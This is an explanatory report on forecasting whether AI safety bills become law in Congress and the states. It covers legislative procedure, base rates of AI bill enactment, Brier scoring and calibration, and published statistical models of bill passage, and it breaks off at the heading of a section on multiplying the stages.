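# Forecasting whether AI safety bills become law: veto players, committees and legislative calendars

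## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Legislative forecasting means estimating how likely a bill is to become law. An AI safety bill is a proposed law that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, usually by placing duties on the companies that develop them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for developers of the most capable models. Congress was far from doing so in September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

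Forecasters predict whether a bill will be enacted, meaning that it wins every vote and any signature it needs. A bill that passes the House by a large majority but sits in the Senate until the session ends has failed, just like a bill that no committee ever considered.

### What counts as an AI law

The answer to "Will Congress pass an AI law?" depends on what counts as an AI law. In May 2025, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The statute mentions artificial intelligence, so "a federal law that mentions AI" was enacted in 2025. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, a question put to a crowd of forecasters about the same year, closed with the answer no.

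Both answers are right. For RAND's question, a bill had to use AI-specific terms, target AI in particular rather than technology in general, and create binding requirements, such as mandatory standards, prohibited uses or a compliance mechanism with enforcement. Research funding, study committees, bare definitions of AI and executive orders did not count. RAND's background note had already ruled out the act because it covers the publication of content and does not directly regulate AI systems or their development, though a ban on publishing AI-made images is arguably a "prohibited use".

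A stricter definition would count only laws that bind the developers of the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would qualify. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties grow with the size of the company. All of them would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit. The largest of these would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that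 defied the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

The same bill contains preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. Other proposals have contained little besides preemption. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws. If Congress enacted only that, a forecaster who had predicted "some federal AI law" would be right, but a reader who took the forecast to mean safety rules would have been misled. Such a law would probably not count under RAND's criteria, since it binds states and sets no standard for any AI system. However, RAND's staff kept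 the right to settle unclear cases by the "spirit" of the question, so some of the uncertainty in a forecast like this is about how they would rule.

A provision can also become law as part of a larger bill. Gold (2026) described one attempt in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Members try to attach other measures to the annual defense bill because it is a must-pass bill, one that leaders feel bound to enact by a deadline. An antitrust exemption lifts a restriction, so it would likely fail RAND's test. A binding safety standard in the same bill would pass, because RAND's criteria concern what a bill contains, not its title. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's text through another bill, anyone tracking the act by its number would still see it stuck in committee.

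These definitions nest, so a forecaster can easily check whether their probabilities are consistent. Any law that binds frontier developers also mentions AI, so a law binding frontier developers can't be more likely than a law mentioning AI. If someone gives the FRONTIER Act a 10% chance of becoming law by some date, but gives "any law binding frontier developers" 5% by the same date, at least one of those probabilities is wrong. The date also matters because a bill in Congress can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. After that, its sponsors have to introduce a new bill.

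### A bill's path through Congress

The FRONTIER Act shows the early steps. It began as part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would have preempted state laws for three years. Obernolte's office explained in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft was meant to gather comments before its formal introduction as a bill.

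The bill was introduced on 23 July, with four more members as sponsors, and became H.R. 9925. The Speaker then referred it to the committees whose subjects it covers, Energy and Commerce and also Science, Space, and Technology. At this point LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, listed the bill at "25% progression". That figure shows how far the bill has moved through the legislative process, not its chance of enactment, and reading it as a probability would be badly wrong for nearly every bill.

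The bill next goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair chooses which ones get attention (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). Hearings are optional, but a bill normally needs a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full House. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win. In August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a September markup and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce.

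A bill reported by committee goes onto a calendar, but that doesn't guarantee a floor vote. Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. Majority-party leaders decide which bills come up, and they have two main ways to bring one to the floor. They can use "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting, or they can have the Rules Committee write terms for a specific bill, which then needs only a simple majority.

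Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, which has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means holding off the final vote by keeping debate open. Ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, so a contested bill often needs 60 votes to reach a final vote that requires only a majority. Senators can also agree unanimously to a shortcut, but a single objection blocks it.

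Both chambers must agree to identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first sent. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does nothing, it becomes law, except in some cases where Congress has adjourned. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the Congressional Research Service calls successful overrides rare, so Congress typically has to accommodate the president earlier in the process.

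A bill on another subject is a better guide to the last few steps. In 2026 Congress rewrote the rules for energy permits. *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing* (2026), from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reports that the committee held 18 hearings with 81 witnesses in producing its text, the POWER Act. The text that reached the president was a Senate amendment to a different House bill, H.R. 2347, so a forecast about "the POWER Act" and a forecast about "permitting reform" were forecasts of different events. The amendment went before the Rules Committee on 30 November. The House accepted it the next day and Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026) and *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*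 (2026). The last steps can therefore take only four days after a very long wait.

A state bill takes a similar path, through two chambers (one in Nebraska) to a governor. The main differences are that most state legislatures sit for only part of the year and that few give a minority nearly as much power to block a vote as the U.S. Senate does.

### Base rates and calibration

If a forecaster gives a bill a 10% chance and it passes, that result alone doesn't show whether the forecast was bad, because one in ten bills given a 10% chance should pass. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts.

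The natural starting point for a forecast is the base rate, the share of comparable past bills that became law. The base rate depends heavily on which bills are chosen for comparison (the reference class), and that choice depends on the definition of the event. All bills that mention AI make up one class, and bills that bind developers make up a much smaller one.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of poor calibration in a table that groups 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, which is fine, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were still informative, since rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but the high probabilities should have been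 lower. A person who follows AI bills closely could easily make the same mistake.

Calibration alone isn't enough. A forecaster who gives every bill the base rate will be well calibrated but no help to someone who wants to know about a particular bill.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score. To calculate it, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, one counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, takes the difference between each forecast and its outcome, squares the differences and averages them. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% for a bill that fails costs 0.1² = 0.01, and the same forecast for a bill that passes costs 0.9² = 0.81. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

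Suppose 4 of 100 bills become law. The simplest forecast, that no bill ever passes, is right 96% of the time but contains no information about any particular bill. The table compares it with three other ways of forecasting the same 100 bills. "Accuracy" treats any probability below 50% as a prediction that the bill will fail.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every bill | 96% | 0.0400 |
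| 4% for every bill | 96% | 0.0384 |
| 30% for every bill | 96% | 0.1060 |
| 30% for ten promising bills (3 pass), 1.1% for the other ninety (1 passes) | 96% | 0.0309 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. It doesn't distinguish the wild optimist in the third row from the well-informed forecaster in the fourth, because neither ever gives a probability above 50%. A sensible forecaster will seldom go above 50% for an event this rare, so accuracy mostly measures how rare the event is.

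The percentage of correct forecasts can be misleading when the event is rare. The meteorologist Allan Murphy has retold the case of Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who in 1884 published tornado forecasts that were more than 95% correct. Tornadoes are so uncommon that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right about 98% of the time, but it would have missed every tornado, including the ones Finley correctly forecast.

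A little algebra shows what the Brier score does differently. If a share *p* of bills pass and a forecaster gives every bill the same probability *q*, the score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), depends only on the base rate. At 4% it is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The second term is the penalty for stating something other than the base rate. It is zero for a forecast of 4%, 0.0016 for 0% and 0.0676 for 30%. So a forecaster who cannot tell one bill from another does best by stating the base rate. Brier made this point in 1950, adding that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones.

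To score below 0.0384, a forecaster has to separate likely bills from unlikely ones. The forecast in the fourth row does this, and its score is about 20% better than the base rate's, even though seven of the ten promising bills fail. Skill at forecasting rare events tends to look like this, and it can be hard to recognise from outside because most bills given a 30% chance will fail, making the forecaster look wrong.

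Published scores are not comparable across different sets of bills. A constant forecast of 50% on events that happen half the time scores 0.25, but it shows no less skill than the constant forecast of 4% that scores 0.0384. Differences between forecasts' scores are also small when the event is rare. If a fifth bill had passed out of the 100, the score for "4% for every bill" would have risen from 0.0384 to 0.0476, a change nearly six times as large as the gap between that forecast and "never". Showing that one forecaster is better than another therefore requires many bills, and there have not been many AI safety bills.

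Whether a bill deserves a forecast of 30% or 1% depends partly on how often similar bills have become law, a rate that statistical models of bill passage can refine. It also depends on the positions of the veto players (the actors whose agreement a new law needs), the choices of committee chairs and floor leaders, and the time left on the calendar. All of these vary between Congress, the states, the European Union and national parliaments. Public support and advocates' attention also raise people's estimates, whether or not they make a bill more likely to pass.

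## How often AI bills become law

Most bills in Congress fail, whatever their subject. Of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, which John Nay used to build a statistical model of passage, 2,513 (3.6%) became law. The rate seems to have fallen since. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, counted 274 laws from the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). According to Rogers (2025) of the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, 19,316 measures were introduced in that Congress, so about 1.4% became law. Rogers gives a success rate of 3.3% because he counts 636 bills as "passed", which must include many that never became law.

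Counts of the bills Congress enacted in 2025 vary even more. Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025) cites a Washington Post count of 38 bills by 22 December. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws for the session, several of which the president signed in January 2026. The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025), a republished analysis by the tracking site GovTrack, gives 61 laws by the usual count, but 196 enacted bills when it includes those whose text became law inside a larger bill.

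From January to August 2026, the two chambers of Congress passed 649 measures, but only 34 public laws resulted, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Many of the 649 were simple resolutions, which express the view of one chamber and can't become law. Members introduced 5,069 bills and 191 joint resolutions in the same months. Dividing 34 by that total of 5,260 doesn't give a base rate either, because some of the 34 laws began as bills in 2025 and most of the new bills still had months to go. Legis1 found that Congresses since 2003 nearly doubled their number of laws after their 534th day, so a rate calculated at that point would be far too low.

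### AI bills in Congress

In *From Proposals to Enactment*, a poster at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tried to count the federal AI bills. They collected 150 from Congress.gov, dating from 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by outcome. Three became law, none of them on AI safety, and Congress "declined" one. Another 89 stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired and 13 were on a legislative calendar.

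Of the 150 AI bills counted in Khan and colleagues' poster, three passed (2%) and one was declined. The poster's headline figure is an "action rate" of 4.23%, compared with 6.25% for all bills. Khan and colleagues define the action rate as passed bills plus declined bills, divided by all bills proposed. Their own counts give (3 + 1)/150, or 2.7%. Six bills out of 142 would give 4.23%, but neither number is on the poster. The poster's categories also add up to 146, and reach 150 only if the four finished bills are counted twice, once as a group and once as "passed" or "declined".

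The mistake matters because others cite the number. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation* (2026) repeats the 4.23% as the share of AI bills that reach "any terminal outcome". A reader who took that for the share that become law would overestimate the share by about a factor of two.

Correcting the figure makes AI bills look even worse next to the 6.25%, so the poster's broader point, that Congress rarely acts on AI bills, may well be right. It's much less clear that AI bills do worse than other bills. At the 2001–2015 rate of 3.6%, 150 bills would produce about five laws, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about a fifth of the time. The bills from 2025 also had about sixteen months left when the data ended, so a few of the "stalled" ones may still have had a chance of passing.

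The 150 bills can't be all the AI bills of the period. Members proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023 alone, up from 88 in 2022, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), counts 25 federal AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, including large bills with AI provisions. The 25 laws and the 150 bills come from different sets, so one shouldn't be divided by the other, but the comparison suggests that the count of three covers fairly narrow successes.

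In the poster's abstract, Khan and colleagues also claim "statistically significant evidence" that having more sponsors hurts a bill's progress, which would be surprising and useful if true. They fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to see which of twelve features are associated with stalling. The number of sponsors had a p-value of 0.027, meaning that a link at least this strong would turn up 2.7% of the time if the number of sponsors made no difference.

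But they tested twelve features. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of 0.027 or lower about 28% of the time. The poster mentions a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For twelve tests the threshold is 0.0042, and 0.027 is more than six times that. It would fail even with two tests. The printed p-values seem unlikely to include the correction already. Correcting them would mean multiplying each by twelve and capping it at 1, so most of the features that don't matter would show a p-value of 1, and none does.

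Even a smaller p-value wouldn't show that sponsors hurt a bill. Only four bills in the sample passed or were declined, so the model was fitted to almost no successes. If "stalled" means the 89 bills stuck in committee, the model mostly compares them with bills that saw no action, expired or waited on a calendar. Bills with many sponsors might stall in committee more often because bills with one sponsor don't get that far. Sponsors can also keep signing on while a bill sits in committee. The result is therefore weak evidence for lowering a bill's odds each time it gains a sponsor.

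### AI bills in the states

State legislatures pass AI bills far more often than Congress does. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients, reports in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that 99 of 634 bills became law in 2024 and 144 of 1,208 in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills likely to create direct duties for private companies that develop or use AI. It counted 210 such bills in 2025, of which legislatures had passed 20.

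| Source and year | Bills | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Local US officials' views*, 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7.3% |
| MultiState, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 210 | 20 (some unsigned) | 9.5% |

The figure in the last row is slightly high because the forum's 20 bills included some in California and New York that were awaiting a governor's decision and could still be vetoed.

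None of these rates is unusual for a state bill. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that under 15% of all state bills become law on average, so a forecaster can't infer much about a state bill's chances from the fact that it's about AI. Whether the bill is in a state legislature or Congress matters much more. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a follow-up to the poster, Khan, Akengin and colleagues studied 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that states enact them at eight times the federal rate. If the federal rate is the poster's 2%, the state rate would be 16%, about what MultiState found for 2024. Khan and colleagues also found that bipartisan agreement was decisive for enactment, which fits poorly with the idea that a broad coalition slows a bill down.

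The trackers also disagree about the number of laws. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 150 and MultiState 144. The gap is much wider for 2024, for which Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 131 laws and MultiState lists 99. Stanford's 2026 report counts a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". MultiState's definition looks broader, since it includes self-driving cars and facial recognition, but its totals are lower. Combining one tracker's count of laws with another's count of bills is therefore unreliable.

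The only way to estimate a rate for 2026 so far is to combine one source's count of bills with another's count of laws. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills. The latest tally of enactments appears to be in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) by Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University. He counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. If the total grows by the same proportion in the second half of 2026, the year will end with about 143 laws, a little under 10% of the bills. This estimate is rough, and California could change it because it usually enacts many AI laws late in the year.

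The number of AI bills introduced is a poor guide to the number that become law. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association, reports that nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation. But between 2025 and 2026 the number of bills rose by perhaps a quarter, while the number of laws seems to have stayed flat or fallen.

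### How the choice of bills changes the rate

Sponsors often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and these companion bills lower the share of bills that become law without making any policy less likely to pass. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, had an Assembly version and a Senate version. The governor needed to sign only one, so a tracker that lists both would record one success and one failure for a policy that passed. If legislators introduce ten proposals, each in both chambers, and one proposal becomes law, the rate is 5% per bill and 10% per proposal. Someone forecasting whether a proposal will become law should use the 10% rate.

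A bill that carries over into 2026 looks like a failure in the 2025 figures, even if it later becomes law. MultiState reports that 44 states began the second year of a two-year session in 2026. In 23 of them, bills from 2025 could carry over, and in the other 21 they died and had to be reintroduced. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that many bills held over from 2025 were already pending when new ones were introduced. The counts also change late in the year. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws from 1,136 bills on 21 November, while the final figures were 144 laws from 1,208 bills.

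A fair estimate of how often AI bills pass needs a set of bills that have all had their full time. Leaving out bills that are still active distorts the rate more than including them. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) looked at 386 state bills as they stood on 20 October 2025. Of the 114 bills in its "responsible governance" theme, 44 had passed, 64 were still active and 6 had failed. The pass rate is 38.6% if all 114 are counted but 88% if only the 50 finished bills are, which is absurdly high as a forecast for a new bill. The second rate is inflated because successful bills finish when the governor signs them, while most unsuccessful ones stay "active" until the session ends.

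Bills in that theme also passed much more often than bills in the others. In "transparency and trust", only 15.5% had passed. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills mostly built institutions and met little ideological resistance. That seems likely, since a legislature can set up a study group without anyone losing money. Of MultiState's 144 laws from 2025, 27 contained no mandates and 22 put mandates only on government bodies. Another 67 dealt with deepfakes. Only 28 placed specific mandates on private companies that develop or use AI, and two of those were safety laws for frontier developers.

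Ceremonial measures also raise the overall success rate in Congress above the rate for substantive bills. In a review of 2025, Rogers (2025) found that 2.3% of federal bills had succeeded, but that a large share of those were commendations and similar measures.

Counting bills whose text passes inside another bill raises the estimate. GovTrack counts 196 enacted bills this way, more than three times the 61 laws in the usual count, and the annual defense bill alone absorbed 40 bills. If AI bills gained as much as bills in general, the poster's three successes would become nine or ten, and the rate would be around 6%. There's no evidence that they do, and a contested safety mandate is probably harder to add to a larger bill than a provision on police first aid kits, which was one of the 40. Still, a forecaster who cares whether the policy becomes law in any bill should start a bit above the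 rate for standalone bills.

A forecast for a binding AI safety bill should usually start lower than one for AI bills in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's 9.5% is a better guide than the 2.3% found by dividing the 28 laws that bind companies by all 1,208 bills, because its bills and laws come from the same narrow set. Most of the 1,208 bills may never have contained a mandate for companies, so they don't belong in the denominator.

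The rate can also be higher for a narrower set of bills. CAID (2026), which tracks AI legislation in Colorado, lists 108 bills related to AI but only 38 with AI as the main subject. Thirteen of those 38 are now law, or 34%, and nine of the 38 were new in 2026. Frontier bills also passed at a high rate in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum classed 2.9% of its bills as frontier and foundation model bills, or six or seven bills, and two frontier bills became law that year. That's around 30%, but with so few bills the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to over 70%. The rate also depends on the category used, since the forum lists another eleven to thirteen bills separately under "AI safety", and including them would nearly triple the denominator.

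Amendments can also move a bill out of the category it started in. Texas lawmakers introduced a broad AI bill in 2025 and then removed many of its duties on private companies before passing it. Every tracker lists the bill as passed, but a forecast that the original duties would become law would have been wrong about most of them.

A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a named federal AI bill becomes law is about 1–4%, with binding safety mandates toward the bottom of that range. For a named state bill that would bind companies, the chance is closer to 10%.

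### The chance that any bill passes

The chance that Congress passes an AI safety law depends on how the bills' outcomes are related, as well as on each bill's chance. If Congress has twenty AI safety bills, each with a 2% chance of becoming law, the chance that at least one does is 2% if they all pass or fail together and about 33% if their outcomes are independent.

Suppose there are twenty bills, each with a 2% chance, and that the fate of one has nothing to do with the fate of the others. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, so the chance of at least one law is

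1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose that every bill has to get through the same gate, such as a president who is willing to sign a law of this kind. The gate has a 10% chance of opening. If it opens, each bill has a 20% chance, independently of the others. Each bill still has a 2% chance overall, because 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. But the chance of at least one law is now

0.10 × (1 − 0.80²⁰) ≈ 10%.

The expected number of laws is 0.4 in both cases, but with the gate, nothing passes nine times out of ten and about four bills pass the rest of the time. Forty independent bills would have a 55% chance of producing at least one law. Forty bills behind the gate would still have only a 10% chance, because adding bills doesn't make the gate more likely to open. If we know only that each of twenty bills has a 2% chance of passing, the chance of at least one law could be anywhere from 2%, if they all pass or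 fail together, to 40%, if at most one can pass.

Federal AI safety bills face the same president, Senate and congressional leaders in the same two years, so whatever blocks one is likely to block many others. A surge of new bills in Congress should therefore change a forecast less than the number of bills suggests.

Outcomes in different states are closer to independent. Each state has its own legislature and governor, so the chance that at least one state acts can be much higher than the chance for any particular state. If five states each had an independent 15% chance of passing a frontier law, the chance of at least one doing so would be 56%. But federal pressure can affect all of them at once. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July, down from 39 at the same point in 2025.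 He thinks the federal efforts may have contributed, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

The base rate for "any federal AI safety law" should come from counting Congresses, because each Congress is one chance to pass such a law. Khan and colleagues found no AI safety law from 2017 on, a period that includes four complete Congresses, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reported in August that Congress still hadn't passed comprehensive AI legislation. If each Congress had a 20% chance of passing a safety law, all four would fail to do so 41% of the time. If the chance were 5%, all four would fail 81% of the time. The record fits 5% better but can't rule out 20%, and the earliest of those Congresses sat before most members had thought about AI safety.

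## Statistical models of bill passage

A statistical model uses the record of past bills to estimate each bill's chance from features such as its sponsor, committee and wording, whereas a base rate gives every bill in a class the same chance. Three published models, from 2012, 2016 and 2018, forecast different events (surviving committee, becoming law and reaching the floor of a state legislature, respectively), so their scores can't be ranked against each other. All three predate today's language models, so their scores reflect older methods.

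### Surviving a House committee

Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, collected the 51,762 bills introduced in the House between January 1993 and January 2011. They counted a bill as surviving if a committee reported it to the full House, and 6,828 (13.2%) survived.

Their method was logistic regression. Each feature has a weight, and the weights of the features a bill has add up to a score *s*. The formula

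p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights pushed most of them to zero, which kept the model small enough to interpret.

The first version of the model by Yano and colleagues used no bill text, only the sponsor's name, party and state, whether the sponsor belonged to the majority, sat on the committee or chaired it, and when the bill was introduced. They then added information from the text in three ways. They sorted bills into types, such as trivial, recurring or important, estimated how committee members would vote from each member's floor votes on bills with similar wording, and used the words themselves as features.

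The models were trained on 45,191 bills from the first eight Congresses in the dataset and tested on 6,571 bills from the ninth, of which 828 survived.

| Model | Wrong predictions | Survivors found (of 828) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No bill survives" | 12.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor, committee and date | 11.8% | 119 | 69 |
| The same, plus the chair's estimated vote | 10.8% | 232 | 111 |
| The same as row two, plus words | 9.8% | 287 | 106 |
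| All features | 9.6% | 314 | 120 |

The error rate makes the gain look small, as it tends to for rare events, so the other columns are more informative. When the full model predicted that a bill would survive, it was right 72% of the time, while a bill picked at random had a 12.6% chance of surviving. But the model missed 514 of the 828 bills that survived.

Yano and colleagues' test shows that members' voting records help prediction, but it doesn't really show that the chair's record helps more than anyone else's. Using the chair's estimated vote instead of the whole committee's led to only 12 fewer errors in 6,571 bills. Yano and colleagues still take the estimated votes as support for the common view that the chair's preferences matter a great deal.

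Many of the words that predicted survival came from minor bills. "Designate" and "located" appear in the titles of bills that name post offices, and "interior" and "resources" may indicate local land transfers. Words that predicted failure included "require" in the body and "prohibit" in the title. A bill that puts duties on AI developers would probably contain both, which would slightly lower its predicted chance of survival. But the weights only describe how wording correlated with survival between 1993 and 2008, so replacing "require" with a synonym wouldn't save a bill.

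### Becoming law

A bill that survives committee must still clear several more stages to become law. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) forecasts whether each of 68,863 House and Senate bills would be enacted.

Nay trained the model on bills from 1993 to 2000 and used it to forecast every bill in the 2001–2002 Congress. He then added that Congress to the training data, forecast the next one, and repeated this through the 2013–2014 Congress. Every forecast therefore used only information from earlier Congresses, as a real forecast would have to. A test that mixes bills from all years is easier, because the model can learn patterns from the same Congress it is predicting.

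The text score works sentence by sentence. An algorithm called word2vec gives every word a list of numbers by learning to predict the word from its neighbours, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Nay fitted one such language model to enacted bills and another to failed ones. For each sentence in a new bill, he calculated how probable the sentence was under each model and combined the two with the base rate using Bayes' rule:

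P(enacted | sentence) = bE / (bE + (1 − b)F)

Here *b* is the past enactment rate for bills from the same chamber, *E* is the sentence's probability under the model of enacted bills, and *F* is its probability under the model of failed bills. If *b* is 4% and *E* is three times *F*, the result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.96), or about 11%. The bill's text score is the average of these results over all its sentences.

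The rest of the information, which Nay calls context, includes the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the number of cosponsors, the subject, the length of the text and the month of introduction. Three algorithms each turned the features into a probability. Two combined many decision trees, and the third was a form of logistic regression. A final regression weighted the three results.

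Nay ran everything twice, once with each bill as first published and once with the latest version. These are the Brier scores:

| Information used | Bill as introduced | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

At introduction, a bill's text alone predicted passage no better than the base rate on this measure. Context did better, and a key signal was whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. This is probably because the sponsor's position is already fixed on the first day and is a strong indicator of access to the people who schedule votes. The text may change completely before the bill passes.

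Later the order reverses, and much of the reason is that 87% of bills never get a second version. They don't move, so nobody rewrites them. A revised text is therefore a sign that the bill has already advanced, and it also contains whatever lawmakers agreed on along the way. (Text didn't win on every measure. On log loss, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, context stayed slightly ahead.)

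Nay's best result used the latest versions of bills, for which the combined model's Brier score was 40% better than the base rate's. But the latest version of an enacted bill may be the text that Congress finally passed, so part of that gain comes from recognising bills that were nearly finished. For a newly introduced bill, the fair comparison is the model's score of 0.029 against the base rate's 0.035, an improvement of about 17%, which still shows real skill.

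The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, shows another problem with comparing early and late forecasts. Nay reports that the model gave it a 23% chance of becoming law at introduction and 60% later. But the bill that became the act, H.R. 3590, started as a short measure on housing taxes for service members, so the 23% forecast was for a bill unrelated to health insurance. The model did better on the 296 other bills with the act's name in their titles, all of which failed. It gave them an average chance of 3% at introduction and 2% later.

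Nay also estimated how each feature changes a bill's predicted probability of becoming law, holding the others constant. Having more cosponsors raised the probability, whereas Khan and colleagues found the opposite in their much smaller set of AI bills. Starting in the House lowered it, even though House bills became law more often than Senate bills overall (4.3% against 2.5%).

### Reaching the floor in the states

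State legislatures provide far more data for a model. In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), who all worked at FiscalNote, which sells legislative tracking, used about a million bills from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. to predict "floor action", meaning that a bill passed its first chamber or got a recorded floor vote there. On average, 41% of bills in a state got that far, but the rate ranged from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

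Eidelman and colleagues built separate models for each chamber because chambers' procedures differ so much. The models used each bill's sponsors, committees and companion bills, along with its official title and description, which together run to about 35 words. They also used an effectiveness score for each legislator, based on how far that legislator's bills usually got. As in Nay's model, a final regression combined the results of three algorithms.

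| Information used, at introduction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict the state's more common outcome | 68% |
| Title and description only | 73% |
| Sponsors only | 76% |
| Committee and bill details | 81% |
| Everything except text | 85% |
| Everything | 86% |

The 86% probably overstates how well the model would do on next year's bills. Eidelman and colleagues tested it by cross-validation, splitting the bills into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. A model tested on a 2015 bill could have been trained on the outcomes of other bills from the same committee that year. Yano and colleagues, who tested on a later Congress, found that including a bill's committee made their forecasts worse, apparently because committees' habits didn't carry over well. Committee and bill details are the most useful set of features in the state model, so some of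 the accuracy they add may disappear when a new legislature takes over.

Accuracy rose to 94% when Eidelman and colleagues' model included events after a bill's introduction, such as amendments and committee votes. This also suggests that a forecaster can gain more by checking whether a bill has advanced than by studying its original text.

The useful features also vary by state, so a rule of thumb like "bipartisan bills pass" may work in some states but not others. Bipartisan sponsorship ranked among the five strongest sponsor features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi but below 200th in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Belonging to the majority party was the top feature in Wisconsin and close to useless in Texas.

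These accuracy figures don't measure a bill's chance of enactment. Eidelman and colleagues say that states enact over 30% of their bills, about twice MultiState's average. The difference may come from how each source counts resolutions or averages across states, but a model of floor action can't confirm this.

### Multiplying the stages

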